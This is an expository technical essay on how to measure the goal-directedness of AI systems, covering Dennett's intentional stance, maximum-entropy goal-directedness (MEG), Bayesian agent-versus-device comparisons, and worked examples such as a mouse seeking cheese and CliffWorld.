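# Measuring the goal-directedness of groups of AI agents

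## What a goal-directedness score measures

A system is goal-directed to the degree that an observer can predict its behaviour well by supposing that it pursues a goal. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) want to measure this because many of the harms they worry about would come from systems that pursue goals. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) use a system's behaviour to calculate the probability that it is an agent with a goal rather than a device that maps inputs to outputs. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) define maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG) as how much more accurately than random guessing one can predict a system's behaviour by modelling it as an optimiser of a given goal, at whatever level of competence fits best. Both measures apply to one system at a time, but developers also run AI agents in groups. A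 group might behave as if it had a goal that none of its members has, or it might have no goal even though every member has one.

### Goals as a means of prediction

Both measures start from an idea in the philosophy of mind. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. An observer who takes the physical stance works out what the thing is made of and applies the laws of physics. An observer who takes the design stance ignores most of these physical details and assumes that the thing will do what its maker built it to do. For example, almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and predicts that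 it will act on those beliefs to further those wants.

In a typical chess position, for example, a player has many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are reasonable. An observer who assumes that the player wants to win can rarely predict the next move exactly, but can rule out most of the alternatives. Assuming a goal concentrates probability on a few actions, and the formal measures quantify how much this improves prediction.

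Dennett concluded that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. The later *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) adds that this holds whatever the system is like inside. By his own account, he had persuaded few people. A measure of goal-directedness doesn't need a conclusion this strong. It rests on a more modest point that Dennett also made, that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it predicts is a matter of fact. He imagined Martians who could compute the motion of every particle on Wall Street, and so predict each movement of a stockbroker's finger as he dialed in an order for 500 shares. If they did not also see that countless other finger movements would have placed the same order, they would have missed a real pattern in the world.

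A goal-directedness score measures how much better an observer predicts a system's behavior by assuming it has a goal. The answer depends on how the observer would otherwise predict it. Orseau and colleagues illustrate this with three cases from Dennett's later writing. Newton's laws give a falling stone's path directly, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves its parabolic path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. A goal is clearly the better description for the network that chooses moves in the Go-playing program AlphaGo, because "it wants to win at Go" takes one line, while a mechanical description is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

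### A biased coin

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation the system can observe. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the supposed agent prefers. The log-likelihood of a forecast is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what then happened. It is zero if that probability was 1, and more negative the lower the probability was. If the logarithm is natural, the unit is the nat.

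Take a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. A forecaster who knows nothing about it gives each side a probability of one half and gets ln 0.5 = −0.69 on every toss, whichever side comes up. (For a fair coin nobody can do better, which is why a fair flip carries 0.693 nats of information.) A forecaster who knows the bias gets ln 0.8 = −0.22 on heads and ln 0.2 = −1.61 on tails, so on average

0.8 × (−0.22) + 0.2 × (−1.61) = −0.50 nats per toss.

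Knowing the bias therefore raises the average score by 0.19 nats per toss. Someone who is 99% sure of heads averages −0.93, which is worse than guessing blindly, and someone who is completely sure of heads drops to minus infinity at the first tail. An observer who assumed that a system pursued its goal flawlessly would also drop to minus infinity at the system's first mistake, so a usable goal-directedness score has to compare the system's behaviour with that of agents at every level of competence.

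### The mouse and the cheese

MacDermott and colleagues explain their measure with the example of a mouse in the middle of a small grid. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse sees where the cheese is, then moves left or right. The example has three variables: the position of the cheese (S), the mouse's movement (D) and whether the mouse gets the cheese (T). A diagram of these variables has an arrow from S to D, because the mouse sees the cheese before moving, and arrows from both S and D to T, because the position and the movement together determine whether the mouse gets the cheese.

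A drawing of this kind becomes a causal Bayesian network when each variable also has a table giving its probabilities for every setting of the variables that point to it. The arrows stand for direct causes, so an analyst can use the network to work out what would happen if someone set a variable directly, for instance by making the mouse turn left wherever the cheese was. MacDermott and colleagues build their measure on causal models because many philosophers, though not all, think that pursuing a goal means having a particular effect on the world.

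A causal influence diagram is the same drawing with a hypothesis about the mouse's goal added. The analyst marks D as a decision, attaches a utility to T (say +1 for cheese and −1 for none), and leaves the table for D blank. A policy is a way of filling in that table. The arrows into D determine what the policy may depend on. If the mouse were blindfolded, the diagram would have no arrow from S to D, and the mouse could not respond to the cheese. The hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese implies certain policies, and the analyst checks how well these predict what the mouse does.

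If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the calculation is the same as for the coin. The best model of a cheese-seeking mouse assigns its choices an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

The comparison with the coin is limited, because predictable behaviour raises the score only if the supposed goal accounts for it. A small calculation from the published definition shows this. Suppose the mouse goes left 80% of the time wherever the cheese is. Its movements are as predictable as before, and an observer who knows the habit still averages −0.50. But this mouse finds the cheese only half the time, so supposing that it wants the cheese, or wants to avoid it, doesn't help the observer predict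 its movements. Its score with respect to cheese is therefore zero.

### Why wanting to do what one did does not count

Any system can be described as a perfect optimiser of a utility function that gives 1 to exactly what the system did and 0 to everything else. Under such a function, the left-turning mouse has the goal of turning left. If a score allowed these functions, every predictable system would get the maximum, and the score couldn't distinguish goal-directed systems from other predictable ones.

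Dennett raised the difficulty with the lectern in his lecture room. One could explain why it stays put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. He replied that this story adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

That complaint is right, and MacDermott and colleagues make it precise enough to calculate with by restricting what the attributed utility function may depend on. The analyst chooses target variables, the features of the world over which the function is defined, and leaves out the system's own actions. Otherwise, as they point out, every deterministic policy would have maximal goal-directedness towards its own actions, given a rich enough class of utility functions. For the same reason, they expect little insight from scoring a language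 model with respect to the text it outputs. They also mention penalising complicated utility functions. A function that merely lists everything the system did is about as long as the list, so a penalty on length counts heavily against it. Orseau and colleagues propose a weighting of this sort in the general version of their method.

Even with the actions left out, a lectern can still score as goal-directed. If an analyst assumes it has two options, staying and moving, and uses its position as the target variable, its MEG is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two options. If the analyst assumes it has only one option, its MEG is ln 1, which is zero. (Both figures are calculated from the definition of MEG.) The analyst therefore has to decide what the system could have done before applying the formula. Comparison with a direct rule works better here, because "never move" is at least as simple as any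 goal one could attribute to a lectern.

A score can also be misleadingly low, because a system may pursue something that the target variables leave out. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides about goal-directedness, and a low score does not show that the system has no goal.

### Three claims about a group

The phrase "the agents' goal" can mean that each member pursues some goal, that the members share a goal (they all pursue the same outcome), or that the group as a unit pursues a goal. People easily shift between these meanings, partly because the same English sentence can often express all three.

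In *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly*, Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2023) distinguish the distributive and collective readings with two sentences about leaves. "The tiny leaves fell from the tree" is distributive, because each leaf fell. "The tiny leaves blocked the drain" is collective, because no single leaf blocked it. The difference is more than verbal. If several careless acts each blocked a drain, somebody had to clear it several times, but if the acts blocked it together, clearing it once may have been enough.

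They then extend the distinction from results to goals. They define a goal as an outcome at which actions aim, not as a mental state. An action aims at an outcome when some state, structure or situation coordinates the agent's actions in a way that would normally help bring about that outcome. Several agents' actions have a collective goal when they aim at one outcome and this is not, or not only, a matter of each action aiming at it separately.

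Their three examples match the three claims well. In the first, two strangers happen to walk side by side to a metro station. Each has a goal, but not the same one, because one may arrive even if the other falls down a hole on the way. In the second, two hunters from villages on opposite sides of a mountain, unaware of each other, set out after the same bear. Both fire when it comes into view, and the two wounds together kill it. The hunters share the goal of killing that one bear, but only distributively. In the third, two friends from a city hide in a tree together, wait for the bear and fire, with the same result. Something coordinates the friends' actions, and killing the bear is their collective goal.

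The coordination need not come from plans or intentions. Butterfill and Sinigaglia allow that scent marks and patterns of behaviour may coordinate foraging honey bees or fungus-farming ants. This makes their notion convenient for artificial agents, whose inner states are much disputed. *Collective Goals*, from Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, gives a similar sufficient condition: something coordinates the actions, and coordination of that type would normally make the outcome more likely.

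Butterfill and Sinigaglia report that some listeners at their talks insisted that the villagers act jointly no less than the friends do, and that others might deny that a collective goal is enough for the friends to count as acting jointly. It is also hard to tell from behaviour whether a pair acts jointly. A record of the fatal moment would look much the same for both pairs of hunters, with two shots and one dead bear. The pairs differ in how each hunter's actions relate to the other's, which would show mainly in what one hunter would have done had the other been late or fallen ill.

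A collective goal is a relation between actions and an outcome, and having one is far from enough to make a group an agent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit require more of a group agent than predictability. It must have states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and the capacity to process both and act on them with some minimum of rationality. Pettit (2023) names five elements: flexibility in pursuing purposes, the acquiescence of the members, the authorising of a voice to speak for the group, the construction of that voice, and a capacity for commitment.

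The formal scores do not cover most of that list. They measure only whether assuming the group has a goal improves prediction. The definition of MEG covers several decisions at once, but MacDermott and colleagues apply it only to single decision-makers, such as the mouse. Members of a group may each see a different part of the world and choose without knowing what the others will do. We therefore need to work out how a score for one policy extends to the behaviour of a group, and whether the group can score higher than every one of its members.

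## Maximum-entropy goal-directedness of a single policy

An observer who knows what an agent wants can work out which actions are best for it, but not how often it will take the others. MacDermott and colleagues therefore build a model agent for every level of success that the situation allows. Each one achieves its level and is otherwise as random as possible. MEG is the predictive accuracy of the model agent that best predicts the observed policy, minus the accuracy of random guessing.

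### The definition

A policy's expected utility under a utility function U is the utility it obtains on average. If the mouse gets +1 for finding the cheese and −1 for not finding it, a policy that finds the cheese 80% of the time has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. An expected utility is attainable if some policy has it, and here the attainable values range from −1 to 1.

Many policies can reach the same value. One mouse might go towards the cheese 80% of the time wherever it is. Another might do so 95% of the time when the cheese is on the left and 65% of the time when it is on the right. Both have an expected utility of 0.6. MEG uses the policy with the highest entropy, which measures how unpredictable the actions are to someone who knows what the system observed before each one:

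H(π) = −E_π [ Σ_D ln π(D | observations) ]

The sum runs over the decisions D, and E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows policy π. The formula gives the even-handed mouse an entropy of 0.50 nats and the lopsided mouse 0.42, so the even-handed mouse is the model agent for 0.6.

Wanting cheese is no reason to be better at finding it on the left than on the right, so a model that included this difference would make an assumption the goal doesn't support. There is also a formal argument for choosing the most random policy. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010), which MEG adapts, proves that this choice guarantees the best worst-case log-likelihood for a forecaster who knows only certain averages of the behaviour, when an adversary may choose any behaviour that fits those averages.

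The entropy is "causal" because each action's probability depends only on information available to the system at the time. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn against maximising the entropy of whole histories instead. That would include randomness from the environment in the entropy, and so favour actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

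With n_D for the number of options at decision D, the definition is

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( ln π′(D | observations) − ln(1/n_D) ) ]

where π′ ranges over the model agents for all attainable expected utilities.

For a single decision, each model agent has a simple form, known as softmax or Boltzmann. If the system observes s, the probability of action d is

π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

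The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0, the agent chooses at random. As β grows, it settles on the best action, and when β is negative, it favours worse actions. Searching over levels of success is therefore the same as searching over β.

For the mouse, the model's probability of going towards the cheese is e^β / (e^β + e^−β). This equals 0.8 when e^2β = 4, so the score of 0.19 nats comes from β = ln 2. Other values of β predict worse: β = 1, for example, gives the cheese an 88% chance and averages −0.53 rather than −0.50. A mouse that always reaches the cheese needs an infinite β. (That its score of 0.69 is also ln 2 is a coincidence of the numbers in the example.)

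At the best β, the model agent obtains the same expected utility as the observed one. In a Markov decision process, the system sees the complete current state before each decision, and the next state depends only on that state and the action. Gleave and Toyer show that, in this setting, the average log-likelihood of behaviour under a model of this kind depends on the behaviour only through the total reward it collects. So MEG for a known utility function equals the entropy of random behaviour minus the highest entropy compatible with the observed level of success, which for the mouse is 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19. The score measures how much randomness an agent must give up to reach that level of success. The lopsided mouse therefore scores the same as the even-handed one, although its movements are more predictable.

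### Goals in different units

Ziebart and colleagues worked on inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a system's goal from its behaviour. In their method, an analyst lists features of outcomes, such as cheese eaten and distance walked, and finds the most random policy whose average for every feature matches the observed average. This policy is again a softmax, with a weighted sum of the features in place of the utility, and the weights define the estimated utility function.

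The maximum-entropy method copes well with imperfect behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues simulated five noisy attempts to hover a helicopter, each 100 steps long, and compared their method with one that looks for a goal under which the demonstrated flight is close to optimal. The other method produced a poor controller because no optimal flight for any of its candidate goals matched the noisy ones. The maximum-entropy method matched the demonstrated performance on average, as its constraints require.

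If an analyst puts a predetermined utility function straight into the softmax with β fixed at 1, the measure depends on the scale of the utilities. Utilities have no natural unit, so doubling them all should make no difference, but as Ziebart and colleagues note, the size of the action values controls how random the model is. For a mouse that always reaches the cheese, MacDermott and colleagues find an average log probability of −0.13 with utilities of +1 and −1, and −0.018 with +2 and −2. The mouse would seem more goal-directed only because the analyst doubled the utilities.

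For the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, doubling the utilities in the same calculation instead lowers the score from −0.53 to −0.82, a score worse than random guessing would get. MEG avoids this because it fits β. When the utilities double, the best β halves, so the model policy and the score stay the same.

Ziebart's own use of the method avoids this problem because fitting the weights also fixes their scale, but it restricts the goal to a weighted sum of listed features. Gleave and Toyer note that researchers often use non-linear rewards anyway and that this seems to work well in practice, although the feature-matching justification no longer applies. MacDermott and colleagues justify the method for any known utility function by treating the utility itself as the single feature to match.

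### How high and how low the score can go

MEG is never negative, because the random policy is always among the model agents. Its upper bound is the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of options. A hundred choices among four options, for example, give at most 139 nats. Larger problems offer more chances to see evidence of a goal, so raw scores from problems of different sizes are not comparable.

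A policy reaches the upper bound if it is the only optimal one. If two of four directions lead to the cheese equally well, a mouse that always takes one of them scores 0.69 rather than 1.39, because wanting cheese doesn't explain why it prefers that direction to the other good one.

A policy also reaches the bound if it does worse on the utility function than every other policy. Multiplying a utility function by a negative number doesn't change the score, so a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, with β = −ln 2. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely a policy's performance on a utility function is to be an accident, and reliably bad performance is as unlikely to be one as reliably good performance. They offer a signed version in a footnote, whose score is negative if the policy does worse than random. Anyone using MEG to check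 whether a system protects something people value would need this version, or at least the sign of β, because a system that reliably destroys the thing could get the same unsigned score as one that reliably protects it.

A system cannot be goal-directed towards something it cannot affect. If no variable downstream of its decisions affects the utility, every policy has the same expected utility. The most random policy with that expected utility chooses uniformly at random, so it is the only model agent, and the system gets the minimum score of zero whatever it does.

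Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) criticise the measure on this point in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They imagine a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every strategy is then equally good at obtaining cheese, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese optimally. They conclude that, on the behavioural definition, any agent is goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

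But MEG gives this mouse zero, as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge in a footnote. They answer that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in that grid, so the result shows only that all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. This answer seems weak to me, because the score they all share is the lowest on the scale, the one that random movement gets for every goal. The objection would be stronger against a measure that divided a policy's success by the best success available.

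In another of their cases, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. They think the reply may fail here because the mouse's choices lead to different states, though all have the same utility. If the analyst draws an arrow from the movement to the outcome, the condition in the published proposition no longer holds. But the proof uses only the fact that all policies have equal expected utility, so it is still valid and the score is again zero.

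Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the answer depends on how the analyst describes the situation. If the target variable is the mouse's position one step before the end, a mouse that always enters from the left scores 0.69. And a score of zero in the empty grid would be the same for a mouse that runs to cheese whenever there is some and for one that ignores it. It means that this grid provides no evidence either way. (Their larger conclusion, that no measure of this kind is objective, rests on further arguments.)

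### When nobody knows the goal

An analyst may suspect that a content recommender is trying to influence its users' preferences but not know in which direction. MacDermott and colleagues therefore extend MEG to a class of utility functions by taking the highest score of any function in the class. If the analyst specifies only a set of target variables, the class contains every utility function over them. If the only variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, every utility function is a rescaled version of one of three: one that is higher when the mouse gets the cheese, one that is higher when it doesn't, and one that is the same either way.

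The target variables can include variables that are not downstream of the decision. An agent that follows instructions pursues different outcomes under different instructions, so MacDermott and colleagues recommend including the instruction among the targets.

The choice of target variables needs care, as a calculation from the definition shows. If the analyst scores the lopsided mouse on two variables together, the position of the cheese and whether the mouse gets it, its score rises from 0.19 to 0.27. The score of the mouse that goes left 80% of the time out of habit rises from zero to 0.19, because a utility function can now reward getting cheese on the left and penalise getting it on the right. In this grid the two variables together reveal which way the mouse went, so a utility function over both is a utility function over actions, which the restriction to target variables should have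 ruled out. Adding a variable can never lower the score, so an analyst who adds variables freely will tend to find goals in almost any policy.

One theorem limits how far ahead an analyst has to look. Suppose that, once the values of some intermediate variables are known, the decisions provide no further information about a more distant target. Then the system's score with respect to the intermediate variables is at least as high as its score with respect to the target. MacDermott and colleagues call the intermediate goals pseudo-terminal, because the system behaves as if it wanted them for their own sake.

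The proof converts one utility function into another. Suppose a mouse is full an hour later with probability 0.9 if it gets the cheese and 0.3 if it doesn't. A utility of 1 for being full is then equivalent to a utility of 0.9 for getting the cheese and 0.3 for not getting it. Shifting and rescaling the utilities +1 and −1 gives these same values, so the 0.8 mouse scores 0.19 with respect to both fullness and cheese.

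The condition matters because the mouse's final position also lies between its movement and the cheese, but position alone doesn't determine whether the mouse eats. A mouse that always finds the cheese ends up on the left and on the right equally often, so its score with respect to position is zero. MacDermott and colleagues say that an agent that is goal-directed towards next week must also be goal-directed towards tomorrow. This holds if "tomorrow" includes everything through which today's decisions affect next week.

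### Computing the score

With several decisions in a row, the value of an action depends on what the agent will do later, and a fallible agent will make mistakes later too. Soft value iteration handles this by working backwards from the last decision. There the value of each action is its expected utility. For earlier decisions, it is the immediate utility plus the expected "soft value" of the next state, which is

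V(s) = (1/β) ln Σ_d exp(β · Q(d, s))

where Q(d, s) is the value of action d in state s. Ordinary planning would use the value of the best action in place of V(s). At each step the model agent then chooses by softmax over the values.

For example, suppose a mouse first chooses between two rooms. In the first, a left turn leads to the cheese and a right turn doesn't. In the second, both turns lead to the cheese. A flawless planner would be indifferent, because it can get the cheese in either room. With β = ln 2 and utilities of +1 and −1, the rooms' soft values are 1.32 and 2, so the model mouse chooses the second room 62% of the time. It prefers that room because it can move at random there and still get the cheese.

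MacDermott and colleagues prove that in a Markov decision process this procedure gives the unique most random policy for each attainable expected utility. The remaining task is to find the best β. The rate at which predictive accuracy improves as β increases is

E_π[U] − E_π_β[U]

which is the observed agent's expected utility minus the model agent's. If the observed agent is doing better than the model, the algorithm raises β. If it is doing worse, the algorithm lowers it. It then repeats the soft value iteration with the new β. For the 0.8 mouse, starting from zero with a step size of 1, β goes to 0.60, 0.66 and 0.68 on its way to 0.69. Accuracy is a concave function of β, so there is no risk of stopping at a merely local maximum. If the observed policy is optimal, the best β is infinite and the algorithm approaches the score without reaching it.

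If the utility function is unknown, the algorithm adjusts the function's parameters at the same time. The function can be a neural network, but then the search may stop at a local maximum, so the result is only a lower bound on the true score.

The analyst may have recordings of a system's behaviour rather than its policy. MacDermott and colleagues say that averaging over the recordings gives an unbiased estimate of MEG. I don't think this can be right if the same recordings also determine β. Suppose a mouse moves at random, either towards the cheese or away from it. An infinite β, positive or negative, fits any single recording perfectly, so the estimate from one recording is always 0.69 nats, while the true MEG is zero. The error shrinks with more data, to about 0.005 nats for a hundred recordings of this mouse. The error could be much larger with a neural network in place of a single β.

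### Two experiments in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested the algorithms in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and aims for the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. Wind pushes it an extra square up with probability 0.3. The reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. They computed MEG both for this reward and for an unknown utility function over the agent's position, which they modelled with a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units.

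One experiment varied the quality of the policy. The agent moved at random with probability ε and otherwise took the best action. The table gives the scores in nats, with the variation between runs of the neural network.

| ε | Known reward | Unknown utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 ± 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 ± 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 ± 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 ± 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 ± 0.06 |
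| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 ± 0.003 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 ± 0.002 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 ± 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 ± 0.007 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the behaviour becomes more random, as they should. (The small rise at the end of the known-reward column may be numerical error. It could also be the unsigned score of a policy that does slightly worse than chance.)

The gap between the columns is more surprising. At ε = 0.1 the agent takes the best action at least nine times in ten, yet its score for the reward it is trying to maximise is less than a tenth of its score for the best-fitting alternative. This is probably because the known-reward score depends only on the reward collected, and random steps near a cliff can lose a lot of it. A few heavily penalised mistakes can therefore give an agent a low score for its intended goal, even if its behaviour is otherwise easy to predict.

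In the other experiment, MacDermott and colleagues used optimal policies and varied the difficulty of the task by extending the goal region from one square to as many as four.

| Goal squares | Known reward | Unknown utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

MacDermott and colleagues report that the known-reward score decreased as the task became easier. They argue that more policies do well on an easy task, so doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. The table mostly shows this decrease, but the score rises again between three squares and four. The first row also shows why the search gives only a lower bound. If the network can represent the true reward, the best-fitting utility function should score at least as high as that reward, but the one the search found scored about 3.5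 nats lower.

For the larger goal regions, the MEG score for an unknown utility function stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that favours only those squares predicts the policy's path better than the real reward does, even though the policy is optimal for the real reward. With four goal squares, the score is 35.4 for an unknown utility function and 18.9 for the real reward.

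Rajcic and Søgaard raise this as a general difficulty. They ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and whether it would still go for the cheese if it could only eat it later. MEG can separate two such goals only if they predict different behaviour in the situations the analyst examines. It then selects the goal that predicts behaviour better, which may not be the one the designer had in mind.

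### Limits

Scores depend on how detailed the target variables are, as well as on which ones the analyst chooses. For example, a variable that records only whether the mouse got the cheese can give a different result from one that records how much it got. An analyst could also easily leave out something that matters. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model GPT-OSS-20B walk through grids towards a goal square. Some grids contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. An analyst who scored the model only on reaching the goal square would have treated those moves as random error.

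In the same experiment, the model chose the best action less often as the grids grew larger and the walls denser. Arghal and colleagues didn't compute MEG, but such errors would lower it even if the model was trying just as hard to reach the goal. One remedy, which Rajcic and Søgaard take from work by Everitt and colleagues, is to measure first what a system can do and then compare its behaviour with the best it could achieve with those abilities.

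To run the MEG algorithms, the analyst must also be able to try out different policies in the environment and see what happens, because recordings of one system's behaviour don't show what the model agents would have achieved. The algorithms don't need an explicit causal diagram. MacDermott and colleagues say that the computation may well be intractable for systems with many variables. Their experiments ran on a personal laptop, and CliffWorld has 40 squares. They leave larger tests to future work.

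A score applies only to the situations the system actually encounters. Two robots might be programmed to behave identically in every room of a building, except that one turns left at the entrance and the other turns right. If both would work purposefully in the rooms on the left but wander about in those on the right, their scores can differ by any amount. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing the environment and observing how the system responds might separate real goals from ones that merely happen to fit its behaviour.

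*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an agent acts on an internal model of the world, and derives bounds on what it might do in environments where nobody has yet observed it. Within those bounds, past behaviour is not enough to predict what the agent will do. MacDermott and colleagues expect that examining a system's internal workings could eventually help with both choosing variables and handling changes of environment, but in 2024 they considered such methods too immature to replace behavioural ones.

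## Bayesian comparison of agent and device descriptions

MEG compares a model agent with random guessing, so a system can score highly even if a short rule would predict its behaviour just as well. Orseau and colleagues instead compare an agent with a device that follows such a rule. They take a record of what a system observed and did, calculate how probable that behaviour would be for an agent and for a device, and use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the system is an agent.

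A device is any rule that gives the probability of each output given the inputs and outputs so far. An agent is a utility function plus a policy that mostly picks the best action according to that function. The same system can be described both ways, and the calculation shows which kind of description predicts its behaviour better.

### Two mixtures and one probability

An observer rarely knows in advance which rule or which goal to test, so each class is a weighted mixture. If w_d is the weight the observer gives to device d before seeing any behaviour, the device mixture gives the observed actions the likelihood

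M_d = Σ_d w_d · P(actions | observations, d)

The agent mixture M_g is the same sum over utility functions. Orseau and colleagues give the two classes a prior probability of one half each, and Bayes' rule then yields

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

To calculate M_g, the observer first works out the best actions for each goal in the given environment. The model agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Nobody knows the error rate ε, so the formula averages over all values from 0 to 1 with equal weight. Suppose there are n options and one best action at every step, and the system took the best action k times out of T. The likelihood for that goal is

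1/(T + 1) · 1/C(T, k) · (1/(n − 1))^(T − k)

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to place k best actions among T steps. The first factor appears because, with every error rate equally likely, every number of best actions from 0 to T is equally likely too. The second factor divides that probability among the possible orders, and the third divides each mistake among the wrong options. If m actions tie for best, choosing one of them brings in a further factor of 1/m.

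A system that makes T optimal choices out of T therefore has a likelihood of 1/(T + 1). For ten moves among four directions, that is 1/11, compared with about one in a million for random guessing. One mistake in ten lowers it to 1/330. If the system never takes the best direction, the likelihood is about 1 in 650,000, still slightly higher than for random guessing. The averaging includes error rates so high that the "agent" avoids its goal, so this method, like unsigned MEG, can count reliable failure as evidence of goal-directedness.

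The device model sorts the system's choices by context, meaning the situation in which it made each choice. For each context it applies a multinomial estimator. If the system visited a context N times and took action i on N_i of those visits, the context contributes

(n − 1)! · Π_i N_i! / (N + n − 1)!

and M_d is the product over contexts. This is equivalent to predicting each action with probability (times taken here before + 1) / (visits here before + n). With four options, an action that the system always repeats in some context gets 1/4 on the first visit, then 2/5, 3/6 and 4/7. So a device description is cheap if a few contexts recur and the system does the same thing in each.

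### The gridworld results

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving in four directions through a walled grid that contained a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon. The agent mixture gave equal weight to four possible goals, one per balloon. A device could react only to its last move and to what was in the cell ahead (a wall, nothing, or one of the four balloons), which gives 24 contexts and more than 10^14 deterministic rules.

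The experimenters chose the triangle's moves themselves. The table gives the negative log-likelihood of each path in nats, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Slow route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Change of goal on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| The same path, no switching in the agent model | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device |
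| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |

The difference between two entries in the same row is the logarithm of the odds. For the straight path it is 6.85 nats, or about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The slow route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, yet its odds in favour of an agent are higher, at nearly 100,000 to 1. The blue balloon was hard to reach, and the longer path contained more moves that the goal predicted and the device model did not. An inefficient agent on a long task may therefore leave clearer evidence of a goal than a perfectly efficient one on a short task.

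In the change-of-goal path, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. Under an agent model with a fixed goal, one part of this walk counts as a string of errors, and the comparison favors the device description by 28 nats. Orseau and colleagues therefore also use a model in which the goal may change at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). A change at step 20 carries a penalty of about 4.4 nats, and allowing changes raises the agent model's log-likelihood on this path by 62 nats. Without a penalty, an agent model whose goal could change at every step would fit almost any path.

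Circling is the clearest case of a device. If the triangle turns at every step, it encounters only four contexts, and the device model's multinomial formula gives a loss of 18.1 nats for 25 steps, close to the published 18.01. Random guessing would give a loss of 34.7 nats, so the device model predicts circling well. The agent model does worse than guessing, with a loss of 37.48 nats.

Wall-following is less clear. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge the temptation to say the triangle "wants to avoid walls", but answer that a simple turning rule removes the appearance of agency. However, avoiding walls was not one of the four goals in the agent mixture. The experiment shows that the rule beats the hypothesis that the triangle wants a balloon, but doesn't test it against the goal a human observer would suggest.

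For the random walk, the device model has a posterior probability of 92%, but this only compares it with the agent model and doesn't show that it predicts the walk well. Guessing uniformly over 100 moves gives a total log loss of 138.6 nats, which is lower than either model's. Both models do worse than uniform guessing because they fit patterns that aren't there, and the device model's loss is slightly lower than the agent model's.

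### The thermostat

Dennett described the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. A small calculation using Orseau and colleagues' definitions shows why more observation may not settle whether this borderline case is better described as an agent or a device. Suppose a thermostat reads only "cold" or "warm" and can only heat or not heat. It has four possible deterministic rules, each matching one goal: heat when cold (stay near the setting), heat when warm (get away from it), always heat (get hot), and never heat (get cold).

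If both mixtures weight their four members equally and use a single unknown error rate, each rule makes the same predictions as its matching goal. The two likelihoods are then always equal, so the probability of "agent" stays at one half regardless of the number of readings.

Using the gridworld's device model would change the result, because it estimates separate probabilities for each context. After 50 cold and 50 warm readings, all handled correctly, its likelihood is 1/51 × 1/51, or 1/2,601, while the agent mixture's is 1/202. The odds are then 13 to 1 for an agent, and they grow with more readings. The thermostat is the same as before, and the odds change only because the device description now has two unknown error rates while the agent description has one.

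### Solomonoff and speed priors

The weights are easy to choose with four balloons, but for an unfamiliar system an observer needs weights over a much larger set of rules and goals. Orseau and colleagues discuss two general options for these weights but use neither in the gridworld.

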